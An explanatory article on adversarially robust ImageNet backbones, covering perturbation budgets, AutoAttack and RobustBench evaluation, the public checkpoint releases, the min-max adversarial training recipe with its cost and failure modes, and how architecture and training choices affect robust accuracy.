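# Adversarially robust ImageNet backbones: how the released models are trained and how well they transfer

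## What is a robust ImageNet backbone, and which ones have been released?

A robust ImageNet backbone is an image-recognition network whose answers stay fairly steady when someone slightly alters a picture to cause an error, and which other people reuse as the starting point for a new vision task. Since 2019, several research groups have published the weights of such networks, which are the millions of numbers set during training. Some people download them hoping for higher accuracy on the new task's ordinary images, on the theory that robust networks learn better features. Others need the new model itself to resist altered images. These two aims call for different experiments, and success at one does not establish success at the other.

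The networks begin as classifiers for ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 validation images for testing. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. At the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 150,528 entries. The network turns this list, layer by layer, into a much shorter list of features (2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50, the convolutional network used in much of the early work). The part of the network that produces the features is the backbone. The last layer turns the features into 1,000 scores, one per category, and the highest score gives the prediction.

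With a new last layer, the same backbone can be used for a new task, called the downstream task, with quite different categories. This is called transfer learning. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a simple and efficient option when there is too little data or computing power to train from scratch.

### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

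Write x for an image, y for its correct category and f(x) for the network's scores. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ for which the highest score no longer belongs to y, where δ comes from a set Δ of allowed changes. The threat model specifies that set. Most of the literature defines it with a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a perturbation budget ε, which caps it:

Δ = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

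Two norms matter for the released models. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker alters three values by +1/255, −2/255 and +2/255 and leaves the rest alone, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 2/255 and an ℓ2 size of √(1 + 4 + 4)/255, or 3/255.

The size of a perturbation budget ε can be interpreted only if the norm is known, because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow very different changes to an image. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an attacker can change a value of 100 on the 0–255 scale to anything from 96 to 104, and can do the same to all 150,528 values at once. An ℓ2 budget of 3 allows a shift of only about 2/255 per value if the attacker spreads it evenly, but it also allows nine values to change from 0 to 1, the full range. Those nine changes far exceed the ℓ∞ budget, and shifting every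 value by 4/255 exceeds the ℓ2 budget because the total change has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

Researchers pick budgets small enough that the true category of the picture should stay the same, and they usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network completely. These choices give a clean mathematical problem but leave out rotations, stickers on objects and colour shifts, which can also fool a network but don't fit neatly into a small norm ball. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore treat robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

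A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly when attacked under a given threat model. *Robustness (Python Library)* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the oldest of the public ImageNet releases, lists a standard ResNet-50, trained on ordinary images, with a clean accuracy of 76.13% and an accuracy of 0.04% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255. A robust ResNet-50 in the same library, trained on adversarial examples generated afresh during training, has a clean accuracy of 62.42% and an accuracy of about 33% under the same attack.

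A model described as robust is robust to particular kinds of change, up to a particular size. The 33% figure is for an attack budget of 4/255. When Engstrom and colleagues doubled the budget to 8/255, the same model's robust accuracy fell to about 13%, and at 16/255 it fell to about 1.5%. Accuracy can also drop when the attack is bounded in a different norm. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained a small ConvNeXt, a modernised ResNet, against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. In its most basic form, it reached 37.1% robust accuracy against those changes, but 8.8% against attacks bounded in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of all the absolute changes), which were not used in training.

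### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

An image counts towards true robust accuracy only if the network gets it right for every δ in Δ. Nobody can try them all. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is intractable in general, and NP-hard for norm balls even when the network has a single layer. What researchers do instead is run an attack, a search procedure that produces one candidate δ per image or a limited number of them. If some candidate fools the network, the image is certainly not robust. If none does, a better search might still have found one that would. So:

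true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attack

and the gap depends on how good the attack is. Certification methods work from the other side and prove that no δ in Δ can succeed for a given image, but the lower bounds they yield often fall far below the truth, especially for networks whose training did not prepare for certification.

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes how the network's loss (its measure of error) responds to each pixel value, moves all the values a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into Δ if it has strayed outside, and repeats. PGD has settings, such as the step size and the number of steps, and poor settings make a network look better than it is. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes most of that freedom. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

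1. A form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss of a classifier.
2. The same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This loss depends on the margin between the correct category's score and its rivals, and it does not change if one multiplies all the scores by a constant, a trick that can otherwise starve the attack of usable gradients.
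3. The targeted FAB attack, which looks for the smallest change that carries the image over into a chosen wrong category.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It tries out changes and observes only the network's outputs, so it still works where a defence has merely made the gradients useless.

Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the ones before it, and an image counts as robust if it withstands all four. (Singh and colleagues describe a version in which the second attack is also targeted, aiming at particular wrong categories.)

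The choice of attack changes measured robust accuracy by several points. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robust ResNet-101 reached 46.5% under PGD with 100 steps and 42.2% under AutoAttack, on 1,000 ImageNet images at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The lower figure is closer to the network's true robust accuracy.

AutoAttack's figure is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and occasionally a loose one. Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Most of the reduction in the later stages came from Square Attack. This was suspicious because Square Attack works without full knowledge of the network, and attacks that have it should do better. The evaluators reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and the figure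 dropped to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

### What RobustBench checks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard and a model zoo, which is a collection of trained weights (also called checkpoints) that anyone can load. It was created because many published defences had turned out weaker than their papers claimed. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, and if another attack gives a lower robust accuracy, they list that figure beside AutoAttack's.

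To keep one standard test meaningful, Croce and colleagues admit only models whose gradients with respect to the input are generally non-zero, whose output involves no randomness, and which don't solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Defences that break these rules tend to make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, and testing them fairly requires an attack designed for each one. The leaderboard therefore covers only part of the field. For instance, it excludes randomised defences, even though they can offer real guarantees.

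A new entry also needs a publicly available paper, and its authors must share the weights with the maintainers, though not necessarily with the public. The leaderboard can therefore include models that the public cannot download. In the 2021 edition of their paper, Croce and colleagues counted six ImageNet entries in the ℓ∞ leaderboard and five in the zoo. They also reported more than 120 evaluations and more than 80 downloadable models across the whole project, but most of these are for CIFAR-10, a data set of 32 × 32 images, and are of little use to someone who wants an ImageNet backbone.

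The ImageNet ℓ∞ track sets ε at 4/255, half the 8/255 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, and measures robust accuracy on a fixed set of 5,000 validation images. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% sampling error is about ±1.4 percentage points with 5,000 images and about ±3.1 with 1,000, the number used for the ResNet-101 figures above. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, because every model is tested on the same images, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is still weak evidence that one backbone is more robust.

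RobustBench ranks models separately on common corruptions, such as noise, blur or fog, which no adversary has chosen. The corruption score is an average over types and severities, whereas AutoAttack approximates the worst case for each image.

### Three ways to reuse a backbone

The new model computes h(g(x)), where g is the backbone and h is the new output layer. Someone who has downloaded g can use it in three ways, and much of the confusion about robust backbones comes from mixing them up.

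Fixed-feature transfer freezes the weights of g and trains only h. Salman and colleagues pass every image of the new task through the network once, record the output of the next-to-last layer, and fit a linear classifier to those features. This takes little compute, and it tests the features directly because the backbone does not change.

Full-network transfer uses the released weights only as initial values. Training then updates both g and h to reduce the loss on ordinary images of the new task:

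minimise over g and h: average of L(h(g(x)), y)

Full-network transfer, which retrains the whole backbone on the new task, takes more compute than training only a new final layer and often gives better accuracy. Object detectors, which locate things in a picture as well as name them, commonly start this way, with a pretrained backbone as their early layers and new components on top. In papers, "fine-tuning" without further detail usually means full-network transfer.

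Adversarial fine-tuning also updates all the weights, but each training step first attacks the current model and then learns from the altered images:

minimise over g and h: average of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(h(g(x + δ)), y) ]

The inner maximum means every step takes several times as much computation, because the attack needs its own gradient computations. Singh and colleagues use this mode to transfer their robust ImageNet models to other data sets, and also to raise a model's training perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 on the same task.

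Only the last formula contains δ, so the training objective in the other two modes does not reward the new model for resisting attacks. Any robustness it has in those modes must come from the weights it started with. Salman and colleagues compare robust and standard backbones using fixed-feature and full-network transfer, and they measure clean accuracy on the downstream task. "Transfer better" in their title therefore refers to accuracy on ordinary images.

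### The public releases

The first sizeable set of robust ImageNet weights was three ResNet-50 models from the MadryLab, Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT, released as part of the software library by Engstrom and colleagues. A year later, Salman and colleagues at Microsoft Research and MIT published a far larger collection, made specifically for transfer experiments. Because they needed networks of the same architecture at many values of ε, the collection covers a wide range, including very small values. This still distinguishes it from the leaderboard models, nearly all of which are trained for the same value of ε.

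The robust models released in 2023 were designed for high robust accuracy and include architectures outside the ResNet family. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) built the ARES benchmark, which compares 55 robust and standard ImageNet models, and made the collection public. It includes vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a set of patches that exchange information, and the Swin Transformer, a hierarchical variant. In the same year, Singh and colleagues at Tübingen released robust versions of ConvNeXt and ViT.

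| Release | Year | Architectures | Norm and ε in training | Checkpoints | Can one still download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MadryLab robustness library (Engstrom and colleagues) | 2019 | ResNet-50 | ℓ2: 3; ℓ∞: 4/255 and 8/255 | 3 robust | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft/MIT robust-models-transfer (Salman and colleagues) | 2020 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 (×2 and ×4), and others at ℓ2 ε = 3 | ℓ2: from 0.01 to at least 3; ℓ∞: several, among them 1/255 and 4/255 | Up to 71 files, standard models included | Yes, from a copy on Hugging Face |
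| RobustBench zoo, ImageNet ℓ∞ (Croce and colleagues) | 2020, still growing in later years | ResNets at first; later also ConvNeXt and Swin | Mostly ℓ∞: 4/255 | 5 in 2021; at least 19 in 2026 | Yes, with the current version of the software |
| ARES (Liu and colleagues) | 2023 | Convolutional networks and transformers, among them ResNet-101 and ViT-B | ℓ∞: 4/255 | 55 in the benchmark, only part of them robust | Yes for ResNet-101 and ViT-B |
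| Tübingen revisiting-at (Singh and colleagues) | 2023 | ConvNeXt and ViT, with a modified first stage | ℓ∞: 4/255, some fine-tuned to 8/255 | Small and large models; total unconfirmed | Public on GitHub in 2023; present state unconfirmed |

Adding up the checkpoint column would count some models more than once, because the collections overlap. For example, RobustBench distributes weights for the robust ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L models whose accuracies ARES reports.

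The Microsoft/MIT weights have been on Hugging Face, a hosting site for models, since July 2023, in Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023). Each file name gives the architecture, norm and budget, but the budget's units depend on the norm. The file *resnet50_l2_eps0.1.ckpt* is a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, while *resnet18_linf_eps1.0.ckpt* is a ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. A literal ℓ∞ budget of 1.0 would let the attacker replace the whole image with another. The files are small by present standards, at 205 MB for the ResNet-50 and 94 MB for the ResNet-18.

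RobustBench is the more convenient source for comparing models from different groups. Its software handles differences in architecture and input scaling, and it loads a model in two lines of code. The older stable version can fail to download the weights automatically, and the installation notes recommend the latest version instead.

Other, smaller releases include the Polo Club of Data Science's *RobArch* (2023), which put the weights of its own family of ImageNet networks on Hugging Face in January 2023.

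No collection in the table first appeared in 2025 or 2026, and recent work still uses the older weights. For their 2026 comparison of robust classifiers with human observers, Reznik and colleagues used four main networks (a ResNet-101 and a ViT-B from ARES, and a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L from RobustBench) and 17 more RobustBench models. They re-evaluated the four main networks on the 1,000 images that ARES had used and confirmed the published clean and robust accuracies.

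## How is a robust ImageNet classifier trained?

Robust ImageNet classifiers come from adversarial training, in which the network learns at every step from images altered to fool it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave this procedure its now-standard mathematical form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

### The min-max objective

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small:

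minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y)

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the largest loss that any allowed change could cause:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is the objective of adversarial fine-tuning, except that the weights start out random and the images come from ImageNet. L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct category. The loss is 0 when that probability is 100%, about 0.69 when it is 50%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

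In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ that most increases the loss on one image while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average across images. Setting ε to 0 gives standard training.

If the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, the correct category has more than half the probability for every δ in Δ, so no attack within the threat model, known or unknown, can make the model misclassify it. In practice, though, training lowers the loss only at the δ that the attack finds, and another δ in Δ may give a higher loss.

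### The algorithm

The attack is normally PGD. For an ℓ∞ budget it repeats one update, with step size α:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to δ), −ε, +ε )

The update uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value, so every value moves by the same amount. This suits the ℓ∞ constraint, which limits the change to each value separately. If the loss were exactly linear, the attacker would do best to change every value by the maximum allowed, even where the gradient is small.

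One step of adversarial training then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct categories.
2. Set each image's δ to zero, or to a random point in Δ.
3. Run K steps of PGD on δ with the weights fixed.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed batch x + δ.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating δ as a constant, and update the weights.

Each perturbed image is used for a single update. By the time the same photograph comes up again, the weights have changed, so the attack starts over. The loss is computed only on the perturbed images. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), an early attempt on ImageNet, replaced only some of the images in each batch with adversarial ones, so its loss also included clean images.

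Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD is good enough for step 3 on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. For five images from each, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in Δ and let it run until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many points, far apart but with nearly the same loss, so one run is about as good as another, at least among attacks that rely on gradients. This is weaker evidence for ImageNet, where the images are much larger and the training attacks stop after a few steps.

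### What Danskin's theorem licenses

Step 5 treats δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on the weights and would shift if they changed. One might expect the true gradient to contain a term for this shift, and computing it would mean differentiating through the whole attack. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 makes this unnecessary. Under its conditions, if δ* is the only worst change, then

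gradient in θ of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = gradient in θ of L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* fixed

For example, let g(θ, δ) = 2θδ − δ², with θ and δ both between −1 and 1. For a given θ, g is largest at δ* = θ, where it equals θ², so the slope of the maximum is 2θ. With δ held fixed, the slope of g in θ is 2δ, which is also 2θ at δ*. The two slopes match because g is flat in δ at its peak, so the shift in δ* as θ changes contributes nothing.

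Salman and colleagues state the theorem for functions that are convex in θ, as does *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A loss is convex if, at the average of any two weight settings, it never exceeds the average of the two losses. The loss of a neural network does not meet this condition. Swapping two hidden units in a trained network, along with all their connections, changes neither the function it computes nor its loss. But averaging the original and swapped weights makes the two units identical, so the network loses whatever distinguished them and the loss generally goes up.

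The theorem has a more general form that does not require convexity, so the failure of convexity matters less. The version in Mądry and colleagues requires only that Δ be closed and bounded, as norm balls are, and that the gradient in θ exist everywhere and vary continuously. Networks break the second requirement because common components such as the ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, have a kink, but training almost never lands exactly on one.

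The more serious gap is that PGD does not find the exact maximum. Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), say the theorem therefore does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, and that the theorem holds for that region. This guarantee is weaker, because the update works against the attack that PGD found but perhaps not against a worse one elsewhere in Δ.

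When several values of δ tie for the worst, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss, although Mądry and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any such step lowers it. Suppose a network has two weights, and two values of δ, A and B, both reach the maximum loss, with gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). If the attack finds A, the update moves the weights by −0.1 times A's gradient, which is (−0.3, −0.1). To first order, the loss at A falls by 1.0 but the loss at B rises by 0.2, so the worst-case loss rises. Moving by (0, −0.1) would have lowered both. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 method, Danskin's Descent Direction, that addresses this by using several maximisers to approximate the direction of steepest descent.

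The restart experiments revealed many separate maxima with almost equal loss, so near-ties are probably not rare, even if exact ties are. The case for adversarial training therefore rests mostly on experimental results. In the runs that Mądry and colleagues report, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

### The 2020 recipe in full

Salman and colleagues trained every model in their collection with the same recipe. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after each batch.

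| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random (training from scratch) |
| Optimiser | SGD, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 512 images |
| Length | 90 epochs |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut tenfold every 30 epochs |
| Attack | 3 steps of size 2ε/3 |
| ℓ2 budgets | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3, 5 |
| ℓ∞ budgets | 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 |

Momentum carries part of each update into the next, and weight decay pulls the weights slightly towards zero. With about 1.28 million training images, the recipe involves roughly 225,000 weight updates.

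The standard models in the collection were trained on the same schedule without the attack, so in the transfer experiments, two networks of the same architecture differ by design only in the norm and budget of the training attack. Larger budgets reduce clean accuracy. The ResNet-50 reaches 75.8% when trained without an attack and 62.8% when trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

Three steps of 2ε/3 add up to 2ε, the full width of the allowed range for a pixel value, so the attack can cross the whole range if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. Mądry and colleagues had used more, smaller steps on CIFAR-10 (seven steps of 2/255 for a budget of 8/255), which add up to 1.75ε.

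### One pixel value through three steps

Take again a pixel value of 100 under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which may end up anywhere from 96 to 104. Each step moves it by 2.67. If the attack starts from the unmodified image and the first gradient is positive, four things can happen:

| Signs of the three gradients | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 102.67 | 104 (cut from 105.33) | 104 (cut from 106.67) |
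| +, +, − | 102.67 | 104 (cut from 105.33) | 101.33 |
| +, −, + | 102.67 | 100 | 102.67 |
| +, −, − | 102.67 | 100 | 97.33 |

Whenever the first two gradients have the same sign, the second step goes past the limit. The attack clips off the excess, and later steps start from the clipped value. In the second row, the value ends at 101.33. It would have ended at 102.67 if the attack had clipped only once, at the end.

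The gradient for a pixel value can change sign between steps because the loss is curved and the other pixel values have also changed. Increasing a value that raised the loss in the original image may therefore lower it in the perturbed one. Taking several steps allows the direction to be corrected, whereas a single large step relies entirely on the first gradient.

An ℓ2 budget limits the length of the change δ across the whole image. The usual ℓ2 version of PGD scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, so pixel values with larger gradients change more. With ε = 3, each step in the recipe has length 2. Two steps in the same direction give a change of length 4, so the projection multiplies every entry of δ by 3/4 to bring the length back to 3.

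### What it costs

Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, which is about as much work as computing the gradient for a weight update. Standard training does this once per image in each epoch, while training with K attack steps does it K + 1 times. The 2020 recipe uses three attack steps, so it takes about four times as much compute as standard training.

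*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the same K + 1 rule, and its timings come reasonably close to it. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with two attack steps took 10,435 minutes, a little over a week, on a workstation with four P100 graphics processors. That is 3.46 times the 3,016 minutes taken on the same machine by a run with about as much computation as standard training, where the rule predicts 3 times. Scaling the two-step run by the rule gives nearly ten days for three attack steps.

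Earlier ImageNet efforts had used even more compute. Shafahi and colleagues mention one that used 10 attack steps and 53 P100 GPUs, and another that used 30 steps and 128 of the faster V100s, and required 31 times as much compute as standard training. Few groups had access to that much hardware, so researchers looked for ways to reduce the compute needed for the attack.

### "Free" adversarial training

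The free method of Shafahi and colleagues updates the weights θ and the perturbation δ together after every backward pass. It can do this because one pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixel values. Ordinary adversarial training uses only one of these gradients at a time.

A single update of δ makes a weak attack, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row. Each repeat starts from the previous repeat's δ, so the perturbation builds up as it would in PGD. The method divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total work constant. However, δ is always out of date, because the method computed it for earlier weights. For each new batch, the first δ also comes from a different set of images.

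On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, four repeats gave the highest robust accuracy. The ResNet-50 reached 43.4% under PGD with 100 steps, after about two days of training on the four P100s, compared with 36.3% for two repeats and 40.0% for eight. Clean accuracy kept falling as the number of repeats rose, from 71.2% with two to 58.1% with eight, as the network saw each batch more times in a row and made fewer passes through the data set.

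The name "free" is somewhat misleading, because the method loses accuracy. At 4/255, the free ResNet-50 reached 31.8% robust accuracy, against 36.3% for the two-step run, and its clean accuracy was also about four points lower. A much deeper free ResNet-152 nearly matched the two-step run's robust accuracy, at 36.0%. It takes about 2.4 times as long to train as the free ResNet-50, which is still less than the two-step run, but anyone who reuses it as a backbone has to run a larger network.

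### Fast single-step training

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that adversarial training works with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is PGD with a single step, if δ starts at a random point in Δ and the step size is 1.25ε. FGSM was one of the first attacks used in adversarial training, but researchers had dismissed it because the resulting networks failed against stronger attacks. The method needs one attack pass and one training pass, so each epoch takes twice as much computation as in standard training.

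They then cut the number of epochs to 15 with techniques from a competition in fast standard training. They raised and lowered the learning rate in a cycle, ran much of the arithmetic at half precision, and began training on small images. An epoch took 20 minutes in the first phase and 96 in the last.

The schedules differ more than the attacks do, as one can see by counting how often each method computes a gradient for each training image:

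| Method | Passes through the data | Gradient computations per pass | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (Salman and colleagues) | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Three-step PGD (Salman and colleagues) | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Free, four repeats | 23 | 4 | 92 |
| Fast single-step | 15 | 2 | 30 |

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a machine with four RTX 2080 Ti graphics processors. Training took 12.1 hours with the fast method and 52.2 hours with the free method, but the free method was running at full precision. With both methods at half precision, the free method takes 38.8 hours, about 3.2 times as long as the fast method.

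The fast and free models had nearly equal robust accuracy. Under PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, they reached 43.4% and 43.3%, respectively, at a budget of 2/255, and 30.2% and 31.1% at 4/255. But the fast models' clean accuracy was lower, by 3.5 points at 2/255 and 5 points at 4/255. AutoAttack would probably lower the robust accuracies a little. Wong and colleagues also published the trained weights.

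### How single-step training fails

FGSM training can collapse within a couple of epochs. The network still does well against the single-step attack, but its accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues had already seen the result on CIFAR-10, where a wide network trained with FGSM correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed images, 90.3% of clean ones and none of the PGD-perturbed ones. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a warning sign because it suggests that the network has learned to recognise the attack itself.

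Small changes to the attack determine whether this happens. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wong and colleagues, with a budget of ε = 8/255, training with a step of size ε from the unmodified image gave 0% robust accuracy. From a random start, the same step gave 44.0%, a step of 1.25ε gave 46.1%, and a step of 2ε gave 0% again.

Wong and colleagues explain that both failing versions produce too narrow a range of perturbations. A step of ε from zero changes practically every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, and so does a step of 2ε from any starting point after clipping. The network learns to resist changes of exactly that size but not smaller ones. When they attacked a collapsed model with PGD, the changes it found did tend to lie further inside the range. A random start with a step of 1.25ε gives a better spread. By simple arithmetic, about 62% of the values end at the limit, and the rest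 fall evenly between 0.25ε and ε.

The collapse is easy to detect. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stop training if accuracy has suddenly dropped. Stopping early raised the two 0% results to 38.9% and 40.4%. Anyone who trains or downloads such a backbone should therefore judge its robustness only by its accuracy under a multi-step attack.

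### Cheaper training since 2025

*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a more recent proposal, saves compute by training on ordinary images for some epochs before switching to adversarial training. It reports using 8–25% less training compute, with robustness equal to or better than that of adversarial training from the start. A reduction of this size is plausible because standard epochs skip the attack. If a fifth of the epochs in a three-step recipe were standard, total compute would fall by 15%. The reported range covers several data sets and architectures, so it is not an estimate for ImageNet alone, and the reduction is small compared with those from free and fast training.

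For many purposes, reusing released weights is still the option that takes the least compute. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared robust networks on three data sets. They trained most of the networks themselves, but for ImageNet-1K they used the weights that Salman and colleagues had released five years earlier.

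## Which later changes made robust ImageNet models better?

The ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues released in 2020 has a robust accuracy of about 35% against AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. By the end of 2023, networks of nearly the same size had reached 50%, and in 2024 a network forty times larger, trained mostly on web images, reached 71%. The later models use the same kind of defence, which is training on images altered by a few steps of gradient attack. They differ in the network, its input layer and starting weights, the training images, and the amount of training.

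The most useful evidence on what each change is worth comes from Singh and colleagues, who added changes one at a time to three small networks, each with and without a new input layer. Every run trained against an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 with two steps of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD that AutoAttack also uses. They tested the results with AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images:

| Network | Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | + start from a standard model | + heavy augmentation | + 300 epochs |
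|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The changes accumulate from left to right, so each gain depends on the changes before it. Heavy augmentation, for instance, has no separate score because a ConvNeXt trained with it from random weights failed. Gaps of less than a point may be noise, since there is only one result per setting.

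### The network

The three networks have between 22 and 29 million parameters and need similar amounts of computation, but their layouts differ. ConvNeXt starts with a fine grid of features and shrinks it in stages, as a ResNet does. A ViT cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and keeps that coarse grid to the end. Isotropic ConvNeXt has the same layout as a ViT but uses convolutions instead of attention layers to exchange information between patches.

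In the basic setting, the ViT and the isotropic ConvNeXt both reach about 32%, and the ordinary ConvNeXt is more than five points ahead. The staged layout therefore seems to matter more here than the choice between attention and convolution. With the new input layer and full training, however, the ConvNeXt's lead over the ViT shrinks to 1.4 points.

Moving from ConvNeXt-T to the larger ConvNeXt-S raises robust accuracy more than training ConvNeXt-T for six times as long. With a standard start, heavy augmentation and 50 epochs, robust accuracy is 46.5% for ConvNeXt-T, 52.3% for ConvNeXt-S (50 million parameters) and 54.3% for ConvNeXt-B (89 million).

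Liu and colleagues found adversarial training much more effective on transformers than on convolutional networks, and got their best results with the Swin Transformer. They credit its combination of attention and a staged layout, which they think helps training focus on global features. Swin has a clear advantage over older convolutional networks, but a very small one over ConvNeXt. In Croce and colleagues' RobustBench results, ARES's Swin-L reaches 59.56% and its ConvNeXt-L 58.48%. The gap between the middle-sized versions is 0.3 points.

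Liu and colleagues also claim more than 60% robust accuracy for Swin at this budget, slightly above RobustBench's 59.56%. ARES used 1,000 test images, so the difference is well within the sampling error. The RobustBench figure is the better estimate because it comes from five times as many images and a known attack.

Training can matter far more than architecture. Three groups have adversarially trained a Swin-B, and the robust accuracies of their models differ by up to about 18 points. The model from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) has a robust accuracy of 38.3% on RobustBench. The EasyRobust toolkit's version, trained for 90 epochs, reaches 48.1% in tests by Singh and colleagues, and the ARES version, trained for 300 epochs, reaches 56.2%.

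### The input layer

A network's stem is its first layers, which turn pixels into the initial grid of features. ConvNeXt and ViT normally use a patch stem, which cuts the image into non-overlapping squares and applies the same linear map to each. The squares are 4 × 4 pixels (48 colour values) in ConvNeXt and 16 × 16 pixels (768 values) in a ViT.

A convolutional stem produces the same grid in several smaller steps. For ConvNeXt-T, Singh and colleagues use two convolutional layers. Each applies a 3 × 3 window that moves two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the grid. Normalisation and a GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, follow each layer. Each final output depends on a window of 7 × 7 pixels that overlaps neighbouring windows by three pixels. The change adds 0.1% to the parameters and 2.9% to the computation. The ViT version has four such layers and adds 8.1%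 to the computation of ViT-S. Xiao, Singh and colleagues proposed this four-layer design in 2021 to stabilise standard training.

For ConvNeXt-T, the new stem raises ℓ∞ robust accuracy by no more than a point. Its larger effect is on attacks that the network never met in training. Singh and colleagues tested an ℓ2 budget of 2, which is enough to move four colour values across their full range, and an ℓ1 budget of 75, which is enough to move 75 of them:

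| ConvNeXt-T | ℓ2, patch stem | ℓ2, convolutional stem | ℓ1, patch stem | ℓ1, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation | 28.9% | 40.2% | 8.8% | 18.6% |
| + start from a standard model | 42.4% | 42.4% | 18.9% | 19.7% |
| + heavy augmentation | 38.1% | 47.8% | 14.9% | 24.6% |
| + 300 epochs | 38.0% | 48.4% | 14.9% | 24.5% |

In the second row, where both networks start from a standard model, the two stems perform almost equally. The gap returns with heavy augmentation, which makes the network with the convolutional stem more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but the other network less robust. Whether the convolutional stem helps therefore depends on how the network is trained.

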